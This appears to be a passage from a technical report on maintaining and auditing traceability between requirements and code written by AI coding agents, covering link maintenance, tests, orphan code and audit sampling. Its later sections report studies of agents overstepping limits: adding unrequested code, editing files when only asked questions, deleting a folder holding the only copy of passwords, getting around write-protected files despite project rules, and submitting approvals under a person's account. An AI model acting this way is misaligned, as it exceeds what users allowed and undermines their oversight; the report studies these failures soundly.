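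This is not a rate of link decay. If an agent breaks the approval check while adding a new feature, the link from R7 to that check still correctly shows that the check is relevant to R7, but the check no longer satisfies R7. A company that uses its links as evidence that requirements are satisfied therefore has to rerun the tests after every change, even if no link has changed.

### Updating links when a tool recognises a change

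One way to slow the decay of links is to update them as people work. Patrick Mäder and Orlena Gotel developed a rule-based way to do this for design diagrams that show a program's classes and how they relate. Their tool records each edit to a diagram. A single edit can be ambiguous, since deleting a class might remove a feature or be one step in splitting the class in two. The tool therefore looks for a sequence of edits it recognises and applies the matching rule. After a split, for example, it could link both new classes to the old class's requirements.

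This works when engineers make changes in the diagram, but many developers, and most coding agents, edit the code directly. Hooks can record an agent's edits, so a company could write similar rules for code. But an agent that rewrites a whole file in one step leaves no sequence of small edits for those rules to recognise.

Mona Rahimi and Jane Cleland-Huang's Trace Link Evolver compares two finished versions instead. It starts from a version whose links are correct. When a new version arrives, it looks for predefined change scenarios, such as merged classes, a method moved from one class to another, or a feature that has become obsolete. Each scenario has its own rules for adding and deleting links. If an agent had moved the approval check to another class, the tool could link R7 to the new class and delete the old link. An engineer can also see which scenario led to each change in the record.

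Trace Link Evolver uses word matching to find newly added functions. It adds a link when a requirement and a piece of code are similar enough and not yet linked. It therefore has the weaknesses of word matching, and could miss the payout file but give the automatic retry a false link to R7.

Rahimi and Cleland-Huang summarise three evaluations in the workshop report by Antoniol and colleagues. In the first, 11 Java developers modified two applications. The second used the drone-control project Dronology during its development and included corrections from human analysts. The third covered 27 releases of Apache Cassandra, a large open-source database. The maintained links were significantly more accurate than links generated from scratch by information retrieval methods, such as word matching, and took less effort to produce.

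Keeping links up to date is therefore better than repeatedly recovering them with a weak method. The evaluations do not show whether it is better than recovery with a current language model, which can recognise the payout file. The tool needs a correct set of links to start from, and a false link in the first version could remain in all 27 releases if no scenario affected it.

Evaluating maintenance is harder than evaluating recovery because every version needs its own ground truth. Precision and recall can also miss changes that matter to users. If a record has 80% recall at two successive releases, it may have kept the same 240 links, or lost 40 of them and gained 40 others. Guo and colleagues point out that the usual scores do not distinguish these cases. They also criticise two other tools that researchers presented as ways to maintain links but tested on only one version of each system.

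A project can use its existing links to find missing ones. *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) trained a classifier to do this for links between issues and commits in open-source projects. It reports precision above 89% in every project and recall of 50%, so an engineer would recover half of the missing links with very little checking. Links from requirements to code are harder to find.

Automated maintenance can also damage a record while correcting it. The tools that Guo and colleagues review usually "update" a link by deleting it and creating a new one. Suppose the link from R7 to the approval check has a note that the head of finance confirmed it in March. If the tool deletes the link because the check has moved, the note is deleted too. The new link correctly identifies the relevant code but lacks the evidence of authorisation. A maintenance tool should instead update the file location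 in the existing link, keep a record of the old location and mark the link for review.

These tools generally don't protect links that people made by hand, either. An engineer might link R7 to the payout file from her knowledge of the business, and the tool might then remove the link because the requirement and the file share almost no words. A company should make sure its tool can suggest removing such a link but can't remove it without approval.

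### Whether developers update specifications

Spec-driven development could make links easier to maintain because an agent can change the specification and the code together. It could also produce many more documents that go out of date. By July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues had found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them new since 2025. One app generator had created 13,749 of those repositories, so the researchers examined 266 active and popular repositories more closely.

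Of the specification files in this sample, 81.5% had only one recorded commit. This figure combines documents with different purposes, so it does not show how often developers return to a specification after implementing it. OpenSpec, which accounts for most of the sample, keeps one current specification for each part of a system and a separate record of each completed change. Developers would not normally edit the record of a completed change, and 95.4% of those records had one commit. Among the current specifications, 47.4% had one commit and 30.2% had three or more.

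Even the 47.4% figure does not measure decay. A specification with one commit may still be correct because the behaviour it describes hasn't changed, especially as these projects had used the tools for less than a year. The count also misses edits made before a file was renamed and combines squashed edits. Conversely, a second commit may only correct a spelling mistake. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that commit counts cannot show decay. To measure it, someone would have to check whether the behaviour had changed while the specification had not.

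Among pull requests that changed a specification, 81.2% also changed code, which suggests that people who edit specifications often edit the code at the same time. But the researchers collected only pull requests that touched a specification, so the figure does not show how many code changes did not change the specification.

The interviews are better evidence that decay happens, but not of how often it happens. Most participants reported that code and specifications diverged, and Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways this can occur. If a specification requires sessions to expire after 30 minutes and the agent implements 60, the agent has departed from the specification. If the company later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the code, the specification is out of date. The mismatch looks the same in both cases, but the first is fixed by changing the code and the second by changing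 the specification. An automatic comparison can find the mismatch, but someone who knows what the company decided has to choose the fix.

Urgent and minor changes are a particular risk. Most participants skipped the specification process for small tasks, and one said there is no time for it when production code needs an emergency fix. Such a fix can still change behaviour that several specifications describe. Participants mostly mentioned checks made when a change was complete, not ones repeated later. One tool maker's checking command, run by an agent, worked only about half the time.

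Specifications can also go out of date faster when they include details of how to build the software. A language model judged that 77.6% of the files in the sample did so. Three quarters of those files named items such as classes, functions, file paths or library versions. If R7's specification names the function that checks approvals, renaming the function makes the specification wrong even though the refund rule hasn't changed. Keeping such details in a separate plan for each change would leave fewer statements to maintain.

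### Blocking changes that break the specification

Most of the methods above repair a record after it has gone wrong. In *The Spec Growth Engine*, Grabowski (2026) proposes blocking a change until the specification and the code agree. Each component has one specification file that lists what the component guarantees to the rest of the program, which files belong to it, and which other components it may use.

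An ordinary program builds a map from the specifications of which components are supposed to use each other, and a second map from the code, based mainly on import statements, of which ones actually do. If the refunds code imports the customer database and the refunds specification doesn't list that dependency, the merge fails. A file that belongs to no component also blocks the merge. The agent must then correct the code or change the specification in the same commit.

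The check needs no language model, so it gives the same result every time. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a working version for Python, Java, JavaScript and several related languages. It is fast enough to run before every commit. It also records test results and discards them when the code changes, so a component can't stay "verified" based on old tests.

Grabowski's claim that the design makes undetected divergence a "structural impossibility" is true only of the dependencies and file ownership that the program compares. If an agent changes the refund limit in the code from 500 to 50,000 euros, the imports stay the same and the two maps still match. A test of the limit might catch the change, but the original design only warns when a promise has no test evidence. The automatic retry would also pass if it were in the refunds file and used the same payment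 service as other refunds, because the check finds orphan files but not orphan functions in a file that has an owner.

In the working version, a person must accept any change to a specification that alters a promise another component relies on. But the program automatically accepts changes to acceptance criteria, the conditions that the tests should check, as long as its other checks pass. If R7's rule about two different employees is only an acceptance criterion, an agent could remove it from the specification and the tests, and the program would list the change and accept it without anyone's approval. A company should therefore state such a rule as a promise of the component and mark the component as protected, so that a person has to decide whether to accept the change.

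Grabowski tested the system on small tasks and did not compare projects with and without it, so the tests don't measure how much decay it prevents. The system is best suited to catching structural changes quickly. It links code to a component's specification, which may cover many requirements, so a company would still need finer links to see which function implements R7.

### Reminding agents of earlier requirements

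An agent is less likely to break old code if it knows which requirements that code serves. *RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng et al., 2026) tested this on EvoCode-Bench, a set of 26 programming tasks in which new requirements arrive over 5 to 15 rounds. In failed rounds after the first, 55.16% of the agents' edits to source files were outside the files that a human-written solution changed. Some of those edits may have been legitimate alternatives, but they give an idea of how often agents change code that belongs to another requirement.

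In one task, an agent building a command-line program added a new command and accidentally disconnected an existing one that scheduled jobs. The scheduling code was still there, so a link from the scheduling requirement to that code would have looked correct, but users could no longer run the command.

Before each round of edits, RepoTrace maps which files refer to which others and notes what has changed since the previous round. A language model then reads the new requirement along with records of earlier ones, and predicts which files the agent should change and which older code the change might affect. Finally, RepoTrace adds this information to the agent's instructions and saves the new record for the next round.

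With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a research agent called Terminus-2, the pass rate on tests from earlier rounds fell from 84.68% in round 2 to 14.62% in round 11. With RepoTrace it stayed above 80% throughout. The later figures rest on fewer tasks, since the average task has about nine rounds, but the difference is large. Averaged over these rounds, the failure rate fell from 42.94% to 10.54%, a reduction of about three quarters. (The paper's figure of 56.78% is the relative rise in the pass rate, although it describes it as a reduction in errors.)

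The benefit depended on the model and the agent. Claude Code did much better to begin with, and RepoTrace raised its share of rounds in which every test passed from 44.65% to 54.87%. With Qwen3.7-Max in Terminus-2, RepoTrace made almost no difference.

These results show that links can help an agent preserve existing behaviour, but Liu and colleagues did not check whether the links were correct. RepoTrace also saves each record before the agent edits anything, so its record for R7 might name the refunds file even if the agent then put the approval check somewhere else. These predicted links are useful as reminders, but a trace record should contain links that someone has confirmed against the finished code.

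### A rewrite that replaces every file

Agents can now replace a whole codebase faster than many companies review their trace records. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Moving the project's roughly 535,000 lines of Zig took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

If a company did this to a system with a trace record, every link to an old source file would break at once. A check for missing files would report all the broken links, which is better than having them go wrong unnoticed, but somebody would have to replace the entire record in a few days. Ordinary maintenance tools would help little, because they recognise changes such as a moved method by finding similar code in the same language.

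Links from requirements to tests that run the program from outside should still hold, because those tests don't depend on the program's language. The company could run R7's tests on the new program and record which functions run. This would produce a short list of functions that might implement R7, although it would include shared code, such as the code that writes to the log.

While translating, the agent should also record which new function replaces each old one. An ordinary program can then transfer the links and list any old function that has no replacement. This is fairly simple if the agent translates one file at a time, but harder if it also reorganises the program, so it would be sensible to translate first and reorganise later.

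Even after a successful transfer, the new system has the same orphan code as the old one, because a faithful translation also copies the automatic retry. Line attribution by snapshots would link every new line to an instruction to translate a file, which does not explain why the original code existed. The company therefore needs to keep the old code, its conversations and its trace record for as long as anyone may ask why the code was written.

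### Recovering all the links at each release

A company could avoid maintaining links by discarding them at every release and recovering them again. If recovery were perfect, this would be the best approach, because no link could be older than the code. Guo and colleagues reject it for real safety-critical systems, arguing that no recovery method is good enough. Discarding the links would also lose those that people had made by hand.

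With the conservative prompt, the debate design described earlier would find about 60% of the payments system's links, and about 36% of the links it proposed would be correct. A perfect record that lost 3% of its correct links at each release would take 17 releases to fall below 60% recall, and about 60% of its entries would still be correct at that point. A company with a good record would therefore make it worse by replacing it with freshly recovered links at each release, though replacement might help a company that has neglected its record for years.

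Rerunning the recovery tool on all 200 files at each release would also produce 504 candidates to check, or about 25 hours of work at three minutes each. If a release changes only 20 files, with an average of 1.5 true links per file, an engineer could recheck their 30 existing links in an hour and a half. Running the tool on only the changed files would add about 50 candidates and another two and a half hours. The engineer should also recheck the links of any requirement that has changed.

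Comparing releases would also be difficult. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so a link might disappear from the record even though neither the code nor the requirement had changed. An auditor would then have to work out whether the software or the model caused the difference.

Recovering links from scratch is more useful as an occasional check on a maintained record. Once or twice a year, the company could run the tool on the whole system and compare its candidates with the existing links, leaving out pairs that a person has already rejected and that haven't changed since. Someone would then review the differences. A candidate missing from the record may be a link that nobody added, and a recorded link that the tool no longer proposes may be out of date. But the tool misses many correct links, so a person should read the code before removing a recorded link.

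## Checking that linked code meets its requirement, and finding code nobody asked for

Even a complete and up-to-date trace record can lead to code that doesn't work. For example, an agent might have written the faulty approval check for R7, in which one employee can approve twice, like this:

```
if refund.amount > 500 and len(refund.approvals) < 2:
    reject(refund)
```

A link from R7 to this code is correct because the code compares the refund with the limit and counts the approvals, but the code doesn't check who gave them. In the TraceDev experiment, Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between the generated code's behaviour and the tests it passed.

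### Comparing a requirement with its design phrase by phrase

In 2009, long before language models could read code, Holbrook, Hayes and Dekhtyar tried to automate this kind of check in *Toward Automating Requirements Satisfaction Assessment*. Their program compared requirements with written design descriptions, but only those already linked in an existing trace record. It split each item into short phrases and paired requirement phrases with design phrases that used similar words. A requirement phrase with no match suggested that the design had left something out, and an analyst was meant to review the results.

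One sample requirement concerns software that counts errors. If an error occurs more than 250 times in a reporting period, the error's code "will be replaced" by a sequence that includes the original code and the count. The matching program paired "the original error code" with "an error code" in the design but found no match for "will be replaced". The analyst would then know to check whether the design omits the replacement or describes it in other words.

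The method takes little effort and can find omissions before anyone writes code. But a phrase in a requirement can be matched to something that doesn't satisfy it. If the faulty refund code stored an employee's name with each approval, a program could match that name to the phrase "second employee" even though no code compares the names.

*Leveraging Transformer-based Language Models to Automate Requirements Satisfaction Assessment* (2023) returned to the problem with newer models. It defines a requirement as satisfied when all the design elements linked to it together address every concept in the requirement. The same applies to code. R7 depends on both the refunds file and the payout file, so checking one link at a time can't establish that the system satisfies R7.

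### Tests, and how to test them

Most teams rely on tests as evidence that code meets a requirement. Suppose the agent links three tests to R7.

| Refund | Approvals | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 euros | None | Paid |
| 600 euros | One, from Ana | Rejected |
| 600 euros | Two, both from Ana | Paid |

The faulty code passes all three tests. Tests take little effort to rerun after every change, but they only cover the cases somebody thought of, and here the third test expects the wrong result.

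Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, and reruns the tests. If it changes `< 2` to `< 1`, one approval becomes enough and the second test fails, so the tests have caught the mutant. If it changes `> 500` to `>= 500`, all three tests still pass because none uses a refund of exactly 500 euros. The developer can add a test for that amount.

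With the extra test, the tests might catch every mutant and still miss the original fault, because mutation testing alters existing code and the agent never wrote the comparison between the two employees. A high score means the tests would probably detect later damage to the code, not that the code was right to begin with.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) used mutation testing on tests that coding agents had added while solving 271 programming tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of 1,962 planted faults, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 faults that the benchmark's tests missed, so they are worth keeping.

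The main drawback is computing time. Running a two-minute test suite on 1,000 mutants takes about 33 hours, although a company can run the tests in parallel or mutate only the code linked to its riskiest requirements.

### When the same agent writes the code and the tests

An agent that reads R7 as "two approvals" will write both code that counts approvals and a test in which Ana approves twice. The test records the misreading as correct behaviour. A developer who later repairs the code will see that test fail and may conclude the repair is wrong.

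Writing tests after the code makes this more likely. Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote most of their tests in this order, and that few of those tests failed before the change and passed after it. An agent that writes tests for finished code can easily take whatever the code does as the expected result. The 68.1% figure doesn't measure this problem, because all the code in the experiment had passed the benchmark's tests before the researchers planted any faults.

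Developers often complain that coding agents misread their requests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. In 27.0% of these, the agent had misread the request, often because the developer had left out something important. One agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps scrolling, while the developer wanted separate pages. If the agent had written tests, they would probably have checked for scrolling instead of separate pages.

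The remedy is to have someone write the tests from the requirement without seeing the code, preferably before the code is written. A new session of the same model may misread R7 in the same way, so a different model or a person is safer. The head of finance could supply a few examples, such as "Ana approves a 600-euro refund twice and the system does not pay it." If two people expect different results from the same example, the requirement is ambiguous, and its owner should clarify it before anyone treats the tests as evidence.

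Even well-chosen tests leave some behaviour unchecked. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared human-written functions with agents' versions that passed the same tests. They then asked agents to change each version. The agents succeeded less often when changing agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Differences in input validation and error handling were among the clearest predictors of these failures. The automatic retry is also error handling, and the tests for R7 may never run it.

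### Properties and formal specifications

A test checks one example, while a property states a rule for every possible input. For R7, the property could be:

If paid(r) and amount(r) > 500, then the number of different employees who approved r ≥ 2

In property-based testing, a tool generates many refunds and looks for one that breaks the rule. Its chance of finding one depends on how it generates them. Suppose each trial refund is above 500 euros and has two approvals, and the tool picks each approver at random from 1,000 employees. On average, the same employee appears twice in only one refund in 1,000, so the chance of finding the fault in 100 trials is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With only three employees to pick from, the tool is almost certain to find it.

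Formal verification goes further by proving that a program obeys the rule for all inputs covered by the proof's assumptions. Someone must write the requirement in a formal language and state what the proof assumes about the database and the payment provider. That effort can be worthwhile for an infusion pump's dose limit or a small piece of payment code, but is unlikely to be for the layout of a monthly report.

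A proof shows that code meets a requirement only if the formula being proved states that requirement correctly. An agent that misread R7 could prove that every large refund has at least two approvals, and the proof would be valid even though the code is faulty. A person who knows the business should therefore check the formula, even if software checks the proof.

Properties can also reveal behaviour that no requirement mentions. A natural rule for a payments system is that the total paid for a refund never exceeds its amount. The retry breaks this rule when it sends a 300-euro refund twice. But the rule isn't part of R7, so someone has to think of it and get it approved as a requirement.

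### Asking a model whether the code is right

A language model can read R7 and the code together and may well point out that nothing in the code compares the employees. This check is quick but not very reliable. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three model judges with human annotators on 200 agent runs. The judges agreed with the annotators on whether the agent had met its task's objective 72.0%, 70.5% and 68.5% of the time. The judges were models from 2025 and had to follow long logs, so a current model comparing R7 with one function should do better.

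False alarms are a particular problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models often rejected correct code. Prompts that also asked for an explanation and a correction made this worse, perhaps because they imply that the code is wrong. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) had already reported the same bias.

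Suppose that 270 of the payments system's 300 links lead to code that does its part correctly. A judge that rejects 20% of the good code and 80% of the bad code would report 54 false alarms and 24 real faults. It would be better to ask the model for a specific case that breaks the requirement, then run that case. If the model proposes a 600-euro refund that Ana approves twice, and the system pays it, a person only has to confirm that R7 forbids this.

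| Method | Would it find that one employee can approve twice? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Only if nothing in the code resembles "second employee" | Reviewing the pairs |
| Linked tests | Only if a test has one employee approve twice and expects a rejection | Writing good examples |
| Mutation testing | No, because it measures the tests | Computing time |
| Property-based testing | Yes, if the property requires different employees and the trials repeat some | Writing the property and the generator |
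| Formal verification | Yes, if the formula requires different employees | Specialist work |
| Model as judge | Possibly | Reviewing false alarms |

### Looking for code that no requirement justifies

The methods above start from a requirement. Finding orphan code requires starting from the code and asking which requirement justifies it. The obvious way is to list every function without a trace link. This list would include the retry, unless an agent had wrongly cited R7 for it, but it would also include a lot of legitimate code.

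The list would include infrastructure, such as database connections, and helper functions, such as one that compares two employee numbers for the approval check. It would also include functions that somebody forgot to link and code for derived requirements, such as a lock that stops two employees from changing the same refund at once.

A program can remove the helper from the list by giving it the same link as the code that calls it. But using calls to assign links would also link the retry to R7, as in link recovery.

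A missing link is therefore a reason to ask whether the code should stay, and sometimes it should. Payment providers do fail, so the company may approve a retry that first checks whether the original payment went through.

Removing code and seeing what breaks is more informative than following calls. Goel and colleagues took 7,660 successful agent solutions from 18 models and divided each into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They then removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests, counting the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. In the payments system, removing the database connection would break almost every test, removing the helper should break a test of R7, and removing the retry might break no tests.

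The method can also report necessary code as unneeded. Suppose someone has corrected the approval check so that it compares the two employees, but no test has one employee approve twice. No test would fail if the comparison were removed, so the method would report the line that enforces R7 as unneeded. Goel and colleagues deleted necessary code in this way when they used only the agents' own tests and the projects' existing tests to decide what to delete. They removed 67.3% of the unneeded code, but fewer than half of the blocks they removed were unneeded, and 10.9% of the solutions no longer passed the benchmark's tests.

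Asking the agents to justify each block and dropping any they couldn't justify was safer, since 65.7% of the dropped blocks were unneeded, but it found only 35.5% of the unneeded code. Both methods are better for choosing code to review than for deleting it automatically.

### How often agents write unrequested code

On short bug-fixing tasks, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's solution were unneeded by Goel and colleagues' test, compared with 14% in the human developers' solutions. On longer tasks, the averages were 20% for agents and 21.5% for developers. Agents' solutions to the short tasks typically had 2.3 times as many lines as the developers' solutions, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation.

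So agents don't clearly write more unneeded code than people, but the comparison depends on the definition of needed code. When the researchers also counted a block as needed if removing it changed behaviour in the same way as the developers' solution, agents had 4.5 percentage points more unneeded code than developers. That standard favours developers because it is based on their own code.

The unneeded code was rarely harmless. In follow-up checks, 89% of the blocks changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error. Little of the code was left over from debugging, and agents wrote 83% of it while building the fix itself, when they might add a retry, for instance.

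Unrequested code can start with a reasonable concern. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an agent asked to add an option for writing tables. A reviewing agent asked what would happen if the user called the reading function separately. The first agent added a reading method, and the solution failed its tests. The paper treats the method as outside the request, but a user who can write such a table may well expect to read it back, so somebody responsible for the requirement should decide whether it includes reading.

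Tang and colleagues looked at episodes in real sessions where developers complained about an agent, and classified 10.2% of them as overreach. Some agents changed the code when the developer had only asked a question, and others added unrequested infrastructure to a small task. The figure is a share of complaints, not of all sessions or changes, so it leaves out any overreach the developer didn't notice or object to, such as the retry.

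In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested whether agents edit files in response to a question. They continued 100 real coding sessions with a model playing the user and asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 created, edited or deleted files in 31 of the 100 continuations, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one continuation, the user asked why the code fell back silently instead of failing, and Kimi K3 edited three files and added a change nobody had mentioned. The rate of unrequested program behaviour is lower, because some edits changed only comments or documentation.

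### How often agents take unrequested actions

An agent can also exceed its instructions without adding any code, for instance by deleting a file or changing a password. A trace record won't reveal this, because there may be no new code to link. The company needs a log of the agent's actions.

Do and colleagues measured changes to code, files and the working environment separately. The table gives their results for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, as percentages of runs.

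| Unrequested change | Writing a function | Moving or deleting files | Running or testing a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed surrounding code | 0.2% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Created files | 4.7% | 2.0% | 79.0% |
| Changed unrelated files | 1.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Deleted files | 0% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Changed the environment | 9.8% | 11.0% | 28.0% |

The 79.0% is less worrying than it sounds because the files were typically test scripts and drafts. The paper's headline rate of 50.5% for changing the user's input also needs careful reading. It comes from tasks in which the researchers compared only the description above each function, not the code the agent had to write inside it, so a retry added there would go undetected.

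Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, focused on agents' actions. They gave agents harmless requests in situations where it was easy to go too far. In one scenario, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to tidy a folder that held some junk files, some project files and the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and it deleted everything.

In the paper's best-known result, the share of runs with an unrequested action rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed an explicit statement of what the user allowed. They used Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 and ran 76 hand-picked scenarios with and without the statement, so the rise amounts to 13 runs. With two other models, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% and from 3.9% to 21.1%. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.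 The statement clearly mattered in the hand-picked scenarios, but 17 points is too high an estimate for ordinary work.

The main benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. The agent product made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unrequested actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because when a person rechecked a sample of 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic check had flagged were false alarms.

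*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of stating the scope. The researchers gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, and the three agents proposed 143 actions outside the authorised scope. The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent was allowed to change, and reran every task. This time, none of the agents proposed an action outside the scope.

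This is a best case, since the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key. In 132 of the original 143 actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read, so the instructions were at least partly at fault.

But clear rules don't always work. Lim and Neo also gave agents a task that required editing a write-protected file. The agents got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 continuations, depending on the model. With a project rule against this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 continuations.

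A written scope is useful even if the agent ignores it. If the task for R7 had read "change only the approval check and add no other behaviour", a reviewer could call the retry unrequested without guessing what the developer meant.

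## Auditing a trace record

An outside auditor usually has only a few days with a trace record and wasn't there when the agents wrote the code. She can't check every link, so she has to work from samples. If she samples only the recorded links, she can find wrong links but not missing ones. A useful audit therefore also samples the requirements and the code to look for missing links.

| Step | What the auditor does | Claim it tests |
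|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees with the company on the exact claim and how to decide it | Whichever the company makes |
| 2 | Checks a random sample of recorded links | Relevance |
| 3 | Searches the code for everything that a sample of requirements needs | Coverage |
| 4 | Asks which requirement justifies each of a sample of methods | Coverage |
| 5 | Tests the code for a few risky requirements | Satisfaction |
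| 6 | Establishes who approved each purpose, and when | Authorisation |
| 7 | Compares the agent's log with a record the agent can't write | Origin |

### Agreeing on the claim before looking at the evidence

The claim "our code is fully traced" is too vague for an auditor to test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that four things must be settled before a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. Zhao adapted this method from professional auditing and has not tested it.

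For the payments system, the claim might be that the record exported on 1 September links every file in release 12 that implements any part of R1 to R50. The auditor might reject the claim if the record lacks more than 10% of the links she finds independently. The company should agree to the 10% limit before the audit, because if it already knows that 15% are missing, it will be tempted to argue for a limit of 20%.

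Zhao allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. Auditors of agent-written code will often need the last one. If the company no longer has the conversation in which the agent added the automatic retry, nobody can tell whether a developer approved it. The auditor should report the approval as undecidable and report the missing conversation as a separate failure of record-keeping. Claude Code, for example, deletes its saved sessions after about 30 days, according to *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), so an auditor who comes once a year will find most of these conversations gone unless the company has made copies.

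The auditor should take her own copies of the code, the requirements and the record before she tells anyone which items she will check. She should also draw the random samples herself. Otherwise, someone could repair the sampled links and leave the rest.

### Sampling the recorded links

The auditor picks 60 links at random, and for each one she reads the requirement and the code and judges whether the link is right. Suppose she finds no errors. If the true share of wrong links were 5%, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

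0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046

If an auditor finds no errors in a sample of 60 entries, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%, because a rate of 5% or more would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. The upper limit after an error-free sample is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. One error among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%.

She needs a larger sample to estimate precision than to show that errors are rare. If she expects precision of about 90% and wants to be within 5 percentage points of the true figure, again with 95% confidence, the number of links is:

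n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3

This means checking 139 links in a large record. A small record needs fewer, because the sample covers much of it. For a record of 127 links, 67 are enough.

Both calculations assume that the checker makes no mistakes, but people often make mistakes when checking links, so it is worth having a second person judge the same sample separately.

### A record that passes this check and omits 173 links

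Suppose the payments company's record contains 127 links, all correct, but the system has 300 true links. A company could get such a record by running LiSSA with its conservative prompt and having a perfect checker reject the wrong candidates. The record averages 2.5 links per requirement, so every row of the matrix can have a mark in it, which makes the record look complete.

The auditor samples 60 of the record's 127 links and finds no errors, and she would find none if she checked them all. The record's precision is 100%, but its recall is only 42% because it omits 173 correct links.

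Zhao cites ISA 315, an international standard for financial auditors, which distinguishes occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) from completeness (whether every event is in the record). To test completeness, auditors start from an independent source, such as a third party's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books. For a trace record, the independent sources are the requirements and the code.

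To trace forward, the auditor picks ten of the 50 requirements at random. An engineer who has not seen the record then searches the code for everything each one needs. Ten requirements have 60 true links on average, and if the engineer finds them all, the record will contain only about 25 of them. The auditor therefore estimates recall at 42%, give or take about 12 points. The real uncertainty is greater, because links for the same requirement tend to be missing together, but the record is clearly far from complete.

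A sample of ten requirements is large enough to detect a record this bad but too small to confirm that a record is good. If only two of the 50 requirements had missing links, a sample of ten would include at least one of them 36% of the time.

The engineer will also overlook some code. If she misses the payout file and the record omits it too, the record will look more complete than it is. Two engineers who search separately can estimate how many links they have both missed. Suppose one finds 50 links, the other finds 48, and 40 are the same. The estimated total is 50 × 48 / 40 = 60. Together they found 58, so about two links remain undiscovered. This calculation assumes that each engineer's chance of finding a link doesn't depend on whether the other found it. If both miss the payout file because it never uses the word "refund", the estimate will be too low.

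The auditor traces backward by picking methods at random from the code and asking which requirement calls for each one. Suppose she picks 60 of the payments system's 2,000 methods, and 45 serve a requirement. The other 15 may be ordinary infrastructure or code that nobody asked for. She would expect the record to have links for only about 19 of the 45. The sample can also lead her to the administration page where staff issue refunds without a second approval, which an engineer starting from R7 might never think to open.

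A random sample of code is a poor way to find one particular method. If the system had 40 orphan methods, a sample of 60 methods out of 2,000 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one, but it has only a 3% chance of including the retry. She should therefore draw an extra sample from the code that could do the most harm. If 100 methods send money, reading 60 of them gives her a 60% chance of seeing the retry.

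Time is the main obstacle to tracing forward and backward. Checking 60 recorded links at three minutes each takes three hours. Searching the whole system from scratch for ten requirements could take two engineers several days, so the client should set aside that time when it commissions the audit.

### Testing the code and finding out who approved it

To check satisfaction, the auditor chooses a few of the sampled requirements whose failure would be most serious. Someone who knows the business writes examples from the text of each requirement before seeing the company's tests, and the auditor runs them on the release under audit. If Ana can approve a 600-euro refund twice and the system pays it, the claim that the system satisfies R7 is false. If every example passes, the auditor has evidence only about the requirements she tested. She can't use the result to estimate a failure rate for the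 others, because she chose the requirements for their risk rather than at random.

She then asks who approved the purpose of each requirement and when, and whether that person was entitled to approve it. She asks the same about any unrequested code from the backward sample, such as the retry. An approval dated after the release may be an honest decision to keep the code, but it is not evidence that anyone permitted it beforehand.

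An approval may carry the name of someone who did not make the decision. Manji, the technical lead of the startup described earlier, compared the code-hosting site's records with saved agent sessions and found that an agent had submitted the only approval for 71 of 263 changes. Over three weeks, agents had submitted all 86 approvals that Manji's account gave to colleagues' changes. For some, the agent passed on Manji's decision, and for others, Manji left the decision to the agent. Manji kept no record of which was which, so the claim that a person decided on each of the 71 changes is, in Zhao's terms, undecidable.

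Manji also checked whether each change had an approval for the exact version that entered the product, and whether the required test had passed beforehand. All 263 changes met both conditions. The check is worth copying because a later edit can leave an approval attached to an old version. This happened to 84 of 332 changes, although colleagues re-approved all but one before the merge. The check took about a thousand automated queries for the study's 786 changes, so a company could run it regularly instead of waiting for an audit.

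### Who wrote the record

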